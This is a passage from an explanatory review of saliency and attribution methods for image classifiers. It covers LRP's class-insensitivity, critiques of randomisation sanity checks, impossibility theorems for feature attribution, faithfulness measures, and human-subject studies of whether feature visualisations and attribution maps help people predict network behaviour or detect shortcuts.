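The reason is easiest to see with α = 1 and β = 0, where every share is positive. Suppose each layer has two neurons, A and B, and each neuron passes 60 per cent of its relevance to the neuron of the same name below and 40 per cent to the other. We start with all the relevance on A to explain "cat", or all of it on B to explain "dog":

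| | Start | One layer down | Two layers down | Three layers down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining "cat": relevance of A and B | 1, 0 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.504, 0.496 |
| Explaining "dog": relevance of A and B | 0, 1 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.48, 0.52 | 0.496, 0.504 |

The relevance adds up to 1 throughout, as the rule requires, but after three layers the two explanations are almost the same. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, a long product of matrices without negative entries makes any starting signal point in the same direction, so the choice of class can change only the overall strength of the map. Negative shares can prevent this. With shares of 160 and −60 per cent, the relevance still adds up to 1, but the difference between the two explanations grows from layer to layer.

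They tested this on 200 ImageNet photographs by comparing the map for the correct class with the map for a random one. The SSIM between the two maps was very close to 1 for the affected methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. They also replaced the relevance in a late layer with two different sets of random numbers and passed both back to the early layers. With most of the modified methods, the two results had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, meaning that they pointed in almost the same direction.

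The common setting of α = 2 and β = 1 had the same problem despite its negative shares. Much larger values avoided it in some networks but gave noisy maps. The basic LRP rule was not affected, because in a ReLU network it amounts to gradient times input. DeepLIFT, which passes back differences between the network's activations for the image and for a reference image, was not affected either. It lets positive and negative contributions influence each other, and when Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT had the same problem.

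Some researchers combine the basic rule in the final layers with the αβ-rule in the convolutional layers, much as the study of tissue images did. On VGG-16, this made the maps respond to the weights, but mostly by making whole regions brighter or darker. The final layers could not change which details the map highlighted within a region. On ResNet-50, the combination did not solve the problem.

These results also cast doubt on some of LRP's apparent advantages. Montavon and colleagues preferred α = 1 and β = 0 partly because its maps changed smoothly as a digit moved across the image. Some of that smoothness may come from the same averaging that removes the difference between classes. Sixt and colleagues accept that such maps can be adequate for some tasks. In brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, for example, small local features predict the disease, and the scan contains no competing object.

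### Objections to the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, agree that an explanation should depend on the network, but argue that Adebayo and colleagues chose tasks that could not show whether it does. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a correct map for the trained network would mark the digit, and a correct map for a random network might too. The two maps would then look alike even if the method were perfect.

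They therefore designed tasks in which the trained network should look at only part of the image. In one, each picture contained a digit and possibly an extra shape. They trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the shape, and each reached 99 per cent accuracy. In another task, they put two small ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. With guided backpropagation and with the plain gradient, the maps covered both photographs for the random network but only the espresso for the trained one, so both methods passed.

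This shows that guided backpropagation does not always ignore the weights. It is weaker evidence that the method can explain a choice between classes. Yona and Greenfeld compared different networks, and training a network to ignore baboons may change its early layers, which do affect guided backpropagation maps. They did not compare maps for two classes within one network, a comparison in which Nie and colleagues had found almost no difference.

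Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the test to rank methods. A method scores best when its maps before and after randomisation have nothing in common, and random noise easily meets this condition. In Adebayo and colleagues' calibration, two maps of pure noise had an average SSIM of 0.00023. A method could therefore improve its score by producing noisier maps, and gradients in deep networks are already noisy.

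Their other objection is that randomising the upper layers may leave much of the network's behaviour unchanged. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can use it, so a correct map should leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to stay important. Suppose one unit is ten times as active as another, and both have random connections to a neuron above. If the stronger unit contributes positively, the weaker one has only about a 3 per cent chance of contributing more.

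Skip connections are an additional reason in a ResNet. They copy a layer's input and add it to the layer's output, so information can bypass the randomised weights. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the new class scores were still clearly correlated with the original ones, so an accurate explanation should change only partly.

They conclude that the test should have only two outcomes, depending on whether randomisation changes the map. This seems right, although an unchanged map counts against a method only if the task is one in which the map ought to change. The objections to the test do not defend a method whose map stays the same when a different class is chosen, because that comparison leaves the network intact. Plain gradients do better under randomisation. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found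 that all the methods it tested without modified gradients responded to random weights. Researchers still use the test on newer designs. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its transformer's maps change greatly after randomisation, which shows that they depend at least partly on the weights but not that they are accurate.

### What completeness leaves open

Integrated gradients depend on the network and satisfy completeness, so their values add up to the difference between the scores for the image and the baseline. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a positive value for a pixel does not guarantee that brightening it will raise the score.

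An image with a single pixel is enough to show why. Let the pixel have the value 0.8, with a baseline of 0:

| Class score | At 0 | At 0.8 | At 0.9 | Integrated gradients at 0.8 | Gradient at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25x | 0 | 1 | 1.125 | 1 | 1.25 |
| min(2x, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| min(2x, 1.8 − x) | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | −1 |

Integrated gradients give the pixel a value of 1 in every case, because completeness fixes the value when there is only one pixel. Yet making the pixel slightly brighter raises the first score, leaves the second unchanged and lowers the third. The value depends only on the total change in score from the baseline to the image, so the function can behave in almost any way near the image without affecting it. Sundararajan and colleagues presented this as an advantage because it let them give credit to a pixel whose gradient had become zero, but it is a disadvantage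 for someone who wants to know the effect of a small change.

The theorem covers methods that satisfy completeness and *linearity*. Linearity here means that if the score is a sum of functions, one for each pixel, then each pixel's value depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients satisfy both conditions, as does SHAP, a widely used family of methods based on the Shapley value. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM do not satisfy completeness, so the theorem does not apply to them.

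The proof makes two assumptions. The first is that the pixel can vary a little in either direction and that the baseline lies outside this range. A black baseline is outside it unless the pixel is nearly black. The second is that the network comes from a family flexible enough to behave one way near the image and another way elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size are flexible enough.

Under these assumptions, Bilodeau and colleagues consider someone who sees only the map and must decide between two behaviours of the network near the image, such as whether the score rises or falls as a pixel's value increases. No decision rule can guarantee doing better than random guessing. The same applies to deciding whether the score is sensitive to the pixel at all, so a value of zero for a watermark on an X-ray does not prove that the network ignores the watermark.

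The theorem describes the worst case, and someone who knows more about the network may do better. For a linear model, for example, the map gives the right answer. But Bilodeau and colleagues also report failures on average in experiments with eight datasets of tables and images. The values still correctly show how the method divides the difference from the baseline. To find out what would happen if a pixel changed, the researchers recommend changing it and running the network many times. The gradient is enough if the change is tiny.

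*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that when several features are strongly correlated, equally good models can rely on different ones, so no complete ranking of features can be both faithful and stable. Its examples use tree-based and linear models, but neighbouring pixels are also strongly correlated, so two equally accurate classifiers might need different maps for the same photograph.

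### Measuring faithfulness

A map is *faithful* if it marks what affected the network's output. The most common measure is deletion, as in pixel-flipping, which removes the highest-ranked parts of the image first. The faster the output falls, the better the map. Binder and colleagues replaced the 30 highest-ranked patches, each 8 or 15 pixels wide, with the same patches from a blurred copy of the photograph, and averaged the results over 1000 ImageNet images. Blurring keeps the colours but removes the texture, so the altered image looks less unnatural than one with grey squares.

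By this measure, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. This nearly reverses the ranking from the randomisation test.

One likely reason is that most ImageNet photographs show a single main object. If a photograph contains only a dog, a map that marks the dog for every class will do well, because covering the dog lowers the score for the correct label. A noisy gradient map may depend more on the class but have its highest values spread over the whole image, so deleting those pixels removes less of the dog. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, many of the pixels deleted using the first map would belong to the wrong animal. Sixt and colleagues say that researchers had overlooked the problem partly because standard datasets lack such photographs.

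Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, offer a single explanation for both results. Guided backpropagation and the positive version of LRP drop negative terms during the backward pass, which makes the map more similar to the input. In their view, such a map shows the information in the image that the network uses, rather than a score for each pixel. Deleting this information changes the output, so the map does well in deletion tests. The map also stays similar to the input when the weights are random. Zheng and colleagues prove this similarity only for random networks with one hidden layer and rely on experiments for the rest. If their interpretation is right, these maps can show what reaches the later layers, but not why the network chose one class over another.

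Retraining avoids the problem of unnatural images. Hooker and colleagues' measure, ROAR (remove and retrain), removes the highest-ranked pixels from the images and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. If the new network is much less accurate, the pixels were important. Sixt and colleagues report that integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did equally badly on this measure, and worse than choosing pixels at random.

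However, ROAR measures what a new network can learn without those pixels, not what the original network used. Suppose a classifier recognises bicycles only by their wheels, and a map correctly marks the wheels in every photograph. A new network trained on the photographs with the wheels removed could learn to use the handlebars and be just as accurate. ROAR would then give the correct map a poor score, even though covering the wheels would stop the original classifier from recognising a bicycle.

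The remaining approach is to construct images for which the right answer is known, as Yona and Greenfeld did with the espresso and the baboon. This can detect a map that marks the wrong object, which a deletion test on single-object photographs would probably miss. But the task shows only which object should matter, not which of its pixels the network used. The network in that experiment was also only about 77 per cent accurate, so for some images it may have used the wrong photograph, and a faithful map would then have marked that photograph. Both methods passed, so the test gave no reason to prefer either.

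According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, many known failures occur when someone uses a method to answer a question it was not designed for, or leaves a choice such as the baseline unstated. The same applies to the measures used to evaluate the maps. If a map is meant to explain why the network chose "cat" over "dog", comparing the maps for both classes on a photograph of both animals, and then covering each animal in turn, is a better test than blurring patches.

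## What people can predict and detect with each kind of picture

Covering the cat and then the dog checks whether a map agrees with the network, but not whether people learn anything from the map. To find out, researchers have run experiments in which people use the pictures, usually to predict what a network will do or to notice a mistake. If the participants do badly, the pictures may be inaccurate or hard to read, or the task may have needed information that this kind of picture doesn't contain.

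### Which photograph excites the unit more?

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) chose a task that should suit preferred inputs. Participants saw reference images for one channel of Inception-V1, some that excited it as strongly as possible and some that excited it as weakly as possible. They then saw two new photographs, one from each extreme, and had to pick the one that excited the channel more. Guessing would be right half the time.

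In the first experiment, ten people did the task with images generated by the method from *Feature Visualization*, with strongly activating photographs from ImageNet, and with no references. They were right 82 per cent of the time with generated images, 92 per cent with photographs, and close to chance with no references. They also answered several seconds faster with photographs. The researchers had included the photographs as a simple baseline and did not expect them to help more than the generated images.

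A second experiment with 23 people gave the same ranking, although the accuracies differed. With nine images from each extreme, accuracy was 72 per cent for generated images and 91 per cent for photographs. With a single strongly activating image, it was 64 per cent for generated images and 73 per cent for photographs, which matters because publications often show just one picture for each unit. People who knew convolutional networks did no better than people who didn't. The first experiment found no significant difference between channels that the researchers had picked for being easy to interpret and randomly chosen ones.

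Photographs may have an unfair advantage as references when the test images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network handles real images, which seems right. Another weakness of the design is that if all the references show a bird on a branch, a participant can match the scene without knowing whether the bird or the branch excites the channel. An accuracy of 92 per cent therefore shows mainly that people can recognise the kind of photograph that excites a channel.

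### What happens if a patch is covered?

Generated images are supposed to be especially good at separating causes from things that merely accompany them. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly excited a unit and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered. They placed the square to lower the activation as much as possible in one copy and as little as possible in the other. Participants had to say which copy still excited the unit more. Both copies show the same scene, so matching the general scene doesn't help.

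The experiment had 323 participants from an online crowdsourcing site, and two of the researchers also took part. Each online participant saw only one type of reference image:

| Reference images | Accuracy of online participants |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Nine generated images | 67% |
| Nine photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred except for one important patch | 66–67% |

Generated images helped a little, but no more than photographs did. People without reference images already scored well above chance, probably because some ways of guessing work better than others. For example, always choosing the copy in which the main object remained visible would have been right about 63 per cent of the time.

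The blurred photographs resemble a combination of the two families, because each one is an image that excites the unit, with the important place marked. However, they did not raise accuracy further.

Lack of effort is an unlikely explanation, since the two researchers did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the online participants. The task itself may have been part of the problem, because a square patch often can't cover exactly the feature that matters, and for some photographs the two copies produced similar activations. Accuracy tended to rise when the activations were further apart. Some units were also much easier than others, such as one that seemed to respond to a yellow and black pattern. Still, generated images are meant to help people predict the effect of covering a feature, so this result also counts against the method.

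### Less extreme photographs and newer networks

Both experiments used Inception-V1 and photographs that excite a unit about as strongly as any photograph does. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, changed both conditions. They repeated the two-photograph task for 767 units in nine networks, ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million. Some networks had learned from about a million images and others from 400 million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

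None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, although it was reasonable to expect larger networks to be. When a network has more units, there is less need for one unit to respond to several unrelated things, and networks trained on more data tend to make decisions more like those of humans. With photographs as references, people were right about 80 per cent of the time for all nine networks. Generated images were less helpful for every network. They worked better for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes than for an ordinary one, as expected if adversarial noise spoils the generated images, but photographs were still far more helpful.

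For two of the networks, the researchers made the task slightly harder by replacing the most extreme test photographs with ones from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. These photographs still activate the unit more than almost all others. With the same reference images as before, accuracy fell sharply when the references were photographs and almost to chance when they were generated images.

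This fits the theorem in *Don't trust your eyes* that knowing a unit's extremes may reveal very little about the responses in between. It could also mean that the less extreme photographs excited the unit through a different facet from the one in the references. Zimmermann and colleagues consider this unlikely because the activations formed a single smooth distribution, but that isn't conclusive, since two facets could produce overlapping activations. Either way, the high scores in the easy version of the task give too favourable an impression, because a photograph whose label needs explaining will seldom be one of the most extreme images for each of the units involved.

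Better generated images might help. Görgün and colleagues tested VITAL's pictures on people, including in a study with 42 participants that covered four class outputs and nine hidden units of a ResNet-50. They report that VITAL's pictures helped with interpretation more than those from existing feature visualisation methods. However, outperforming older generated images is a lower standard than outperforming photographs, which have been harder to beat in all of these experiments.

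### Learning to predict a classifier's answers

The tasks described so far concern single units, so a person could get every answer right and still not know which of those units determined a label. Tests of attribution maps usually concern the label itself.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested whether attribution maps help people predict how a classifier will label new images. Participants studied five images with the classifier's labels and, in most groups, an attribution map for each. They then predicted its labels for seven new images without maps, and went through this cycle three times. Hiding the maps during the test matters because a map could otherwise reveal the label without helping participants understand the classifier.

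The study had 1,150 participants in total and used three pairs of classes. One classifier had to tell huskies from wolves but relied on the background, such as snow or grass. Another separated two families of plants by their leaves, which is very hard for people who aren't botanists. The third was an ordinary ImageNet classifier that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. For the huskies and the foxes, the researchers balanced right and wrong answers so that participants could not succeed just by recognising the animal.

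One control group saw no maps. Another saw maps of where an image tends to attract human attention, calculated without the classifier. This second control checks whether any highlighted picture would make people look more carefully. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions in the last of the three tests:

| What participants saw while learning | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
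|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Map unrelated to the classifier | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Gradient map | 73.3 | 82.4 | 58.2 |
| Gradient times input | 67.9 | 79.5 | 62.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 73.2 | 85.3 | 58.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |
| Occlusion | 78.1 | 82.9 | 55.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |

Across all three tests, Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad were significantly better than no map for huskies and wolves. The gradient map, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients were significantly better than no map for leaves. No method helped with foxes.

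The husky result is the best evidence in these studies that maps can be useful to people. It also shows that people can use image-specific pictures to answer a general question. After seeing which parts of a few photographs the classifier relied on, participants worked out a rule they could apply to new photographs.

Colin and colleagues looked for a reason why the same methods failed on the foxes. Across the three tasks, maps were more useful to people when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more different. Snow and grass look very different, so a person only needs to know that the background matters. If the maps for both foxes mark the ears, a person also needs to know whether the classifier responds to long, pointed or dark ears. The fox maps were no less faithful, as measured by deletion, and not noticeably more complicated. Across the three tasks, the maps that scored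 best on deletion were, if anything, slightly less useful.

This explanation is plausible, and Achtibat and colleagues found the same difficulty with maps that marked the eyes of people of every age. But the explanation rests on only three pairs of classes, which also differed in other ways. The husky classifier, for example, followed an unusually simple rule. If the explanation is right, the maps correctly showed where the evidence was, and participants failed on foxes because they needed to know what the evidence was.

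### Is the label right?

People often want to know whether to accept a classifier's answer. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested whether attribution maps help them decide in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*. They showed each participant a photograph, the label a ResNet-34 gave it and the classifier's confidence, and asked whether the label was correct. Some participants also saw an attribution map from either Grad-CAM or extremal perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that gives the class the highest confidence. Others saw a map from a program that finds the most noticeable object in a picture without access to the classifier.

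Another group saw the image's three *nearest neighbours*, which are the training photographs of the predicted class that most resemble it in the network's last convolutional layer. These don't belong clearly to either family, because they depend on the image, unlike a preferred input, but show what other members of the class look like and don't mark any pixels.

The 320 participants worked either on ImageNet or on 120 breeds of dog. A third of the photographs had correct labels, a third had wrong ones, and a third were adversarial images, which also had wrong labels. Average accuracy was as follows:

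| Shown in addition to the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the most noticeable object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the nearest neighbours were the most useful addition. For example, the classifier had labelled a picture of a bee-eater "lorikeet", but the neighbours showed lorikeets with a distinctive blue and orange pattern that the bird in the picture lacked. A map that marked the bird would have looked equally reasonable whether the label was right or wrong.

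On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with either extremal perturbation or the neighbours than with no explanation. Neighbours from a wrong breed can look so much like the dog in the picture that they seem to confirm the label. For adversarial pictures of dogs, almost any explanation tended to make people agree with the classifier's mistake.

These averages come from a deliberately difficult mixture of images. When the researchers left out the adversarial images and weighted the rest to match ordinary ImageNet, accepting or rejecting labels automatically by a confidence threshold was 80.8 per cent accurate. People who saw only the confidence reached 84.8 per cent, and the best group with heatmaps reached 88.8 per cent. The map of the most noticeable object produced a similar improvement, although it contains no information about the classifier, so the benefit may come from helping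 people look at the right part of the picture rather than from attribution.

Eleven doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers who worked on machine learning did a similar task. The six who used nearest neighbours were right 76.7 per cent of the time, and the five who used Grad-CAM 68 per cent. The groups are too small to show much more than that expertise did not obviously make up for the maps' shortcomings. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen also found that how well a map located the object was hardly related to how well people did with it (the highest correlation was 0.22).

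*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) used two tasks, with nearly 1,000 participants, to test Grad-CAM and three classifiers designed to explain their own predictions. Two of these classifiers compare parts of the image with *prototypes*, which are small patches from training photographs. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was right. They found 60 per cent of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In the other task, participants saw explanations for four possible answers at once and had to pick the correct answer. The class names were hidden so that participants could not rely on what they already knew. They were right about 40 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

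*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises *HIVE* for asking people to rate vague qualities on a fine scale, because their answers are unreliable. It also objects that *HIVE* presented the prototypes differently from how the classifiers use them, by sorting them into classes and hiding how strongly each one matched. These are fair objections to the prototype results, but they have less force against the task of choosing between four answers, which requires no rating. The second objection also doesn't apply to Grad-CAM.

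Kim and colleagues also found that participants preferred a classifier with explanations, and would switch to one without them only if it was about 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate. How much people like explanations is therefore a poor measure of whether the explanations help them. Trust can be misleading too. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) found that the better people understood biased models, the less they trusted them, though it studied loan decisions from tables of data, not images.

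Not all of these results are failures of attribution. A map for "lorikeet" is supposed to show which pixels raised the "lorikeet" score. If the classifier mistook the bee-eater for a lorikeet because of its feathers, a map that marks the feathers explains the mistake well. To judge whether the bird really is a lorikeet, a person needs to know what lorikeets look like. Nearest neighbours provide some of this knowledge, which may be why they did better on everyday objects.

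### Newer tests of maps

Two studies from 2026 use tasks closer to what a map can show. One of them, *Disentangling Hallucinations*, recruited 200 people from 21 countries and showed them maps for photographs that contained at least two objects. Participants weren't told which object each map was for and had to say which class the model was focusing on. This is a good test of whether people can tell a map for "cat" from a map for "dog", a difference that some methods lose entirely. It doesn't test whether the marked pixels are the ones that affected the score.

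*MorphoSHAP* (2026) used a different task with 43 participants. Each saw a heatmap and a copy of the photograph showing only the highlighted region, and had to name the object from four classes or answer "not sure". The researchers kept the visible area the same size for *MorphoSHAP* and the three methods they compared it with, so no method could score higher by revealing more of the picture. The task measures whether a person can recognise the object from the region, so an accurate map can score poorly. If a classifier identified wolves by snow, an accurate map would leave only snow visible and the participant would probably fail to name the wolf.

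Neither task tests whether people can predict the classifier's answer to a new image or notice that it relies on something it shouldn't, so these tasks don't overturn the earlier findings. They do test more precisely what a person can read from a map.

### A shortcut nobody suspects

A main reason to look at these pictures is to find shortcuts, like the copyright tag on the horse photographs. Maps worked well in that case and in the husky experiment. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether maps would also work for someone who doesn't know what to look for.

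The researchers planted shortcuts in training X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, so that they knew which shortcut there was to find. The shortcuts were a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background, and each appeared with only one class. For instance, they put a tag on every hand X-ray from a child who had not reached puberty. To confirm that a network had learned a shortcut, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as relying on the shortcut only if this changed its answer to the expected class more than 85 per cent of the time. A normal network had to do so less than 10 per cent of the time.

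The researchers then compared maps from the two kinds of network, using plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. The maps could show that a network relied on a tag or stripes when the image contained them, but they were less effective for the blurred background. They could not reliably distinguish a network with a shortcut from a normal one when the image didn't contain the cue.

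A small invented network shows how this can happen. Let pixel 1 be a real sign of the child's age, and let pixels 2 and 3 be the two halves of a tag:

S = 3x₁ + 5 · relu(x₂ + x₃ − 1)

The second term is zero unless most of the tag is present. A normal network would have the score 3x₁. Their gradient maps are:

| Image | Map for the network with the shortcut | Map for the normal network |
|---|---|---|
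| With the tag: (1, 1, 1) | (3, 5, 5) | (3, 0, 0) |
| Without the tag: (1, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 0) |

The two maps of the second image are identical, and both are correct. The tag isn't in that X-ray, so it contributed nothing to the score, and a slight change to either pixel would not turn on the ReLU. An engineer could inspect a thousand accurate maps of untagged X-rays without learning that a tag would change the answer. To reveal the shortcut, the engineer has to make a map for an image that contains the tag and for the class whose score the tag raises, as Adebayo and colleagues also recommend. But the engineer would have to suspect the tag already to know to choose that image and class.

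This also explains why the huskies and horses were easier. Every photograph of a husky or a wolf has a background, so the cue was always visible to the participants. The copyright tag was common enough among the horse pictures to turn up when researchers examined many maps. A shortcut is much harder to find if it is rare in the inspected images, or if it was common in training but is missing from the test images.

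Even when the cue is present, a person may not recognise it. A map can mark the background without showing whether the network is responding to the blur, the colour or the objects there. Adebayo and colleagues also found the opposite error, in which maps could appear to show reliance on a cue that the network ignored. Guided backpropagation is especially likely to cause this error because it partly reconstructs the image, so a sharp-edged tag will show up even if the network ignores it. Confirming that the network uses a cue therefore takes a further test, such as removing the tag and checking whether the answer changes.

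The researchers also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants examined a classifier of dog breeds and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend using it. The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible shortcuts. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, a ranking of the most influential training images, the results of a method called TCAV, or only the classifier's predictions. TCAV measures how much a class depends on a concept that the user defines in advance, such as stripes.

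None of the explanations helped people who had no warning. Among those who did, there was evidence of a benefit only from TCAV, and only for visible shortcuts. SmoothGrad didn't clearly help even with a warning. This is worse than the comparison of maps suggested, but the rating may partly explain it, because a participant could notice the stripes in a map and still recommend the classifier for its mostly correct answers. Asking people directly which cue the classifier used would have been a clearer test.

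The full title of *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) makes a more optimistic claim, that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. The paper proposes a way to score every type of explanation on this task. A good score would be encouraging, but it would not show whether people can use the explanation. A computer may find a consistent difference between maps from two networks, but an engineer usually has only one network and no normal version to compare it with.

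In principle, preferred inputs avoid the problem of the missing cue because they don't start from a chosen image. If pixel values in the invented network can range from 0 to 1, the image with the highest score is (1, 1, 1), which includes the tag. When Google generated preferred inputs for dumbbells in a real network, the images also showed arms, a cue nobody had asked for. But a search that starts from random pixel values can miss the tag. Pixels 2 and 3 add up to more than 1 only half the time. Otherwise the ReLU is off, the gradient for both pixels is zero, and the tag never appears.

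Adebayo and colleagues did not include generated images, so their experiment can't show whether people would have noticed a tag in one. People found generated images harder to use than photographs when studying single units, which is a reason for caution. A hospital tag with readable letters might be easy to spot, but a blurred background would probably be hard to distinguish from the blur that many generated images have anyway. If a tag did appear, the engineer could look for X-rays with the tag and make maps for those.
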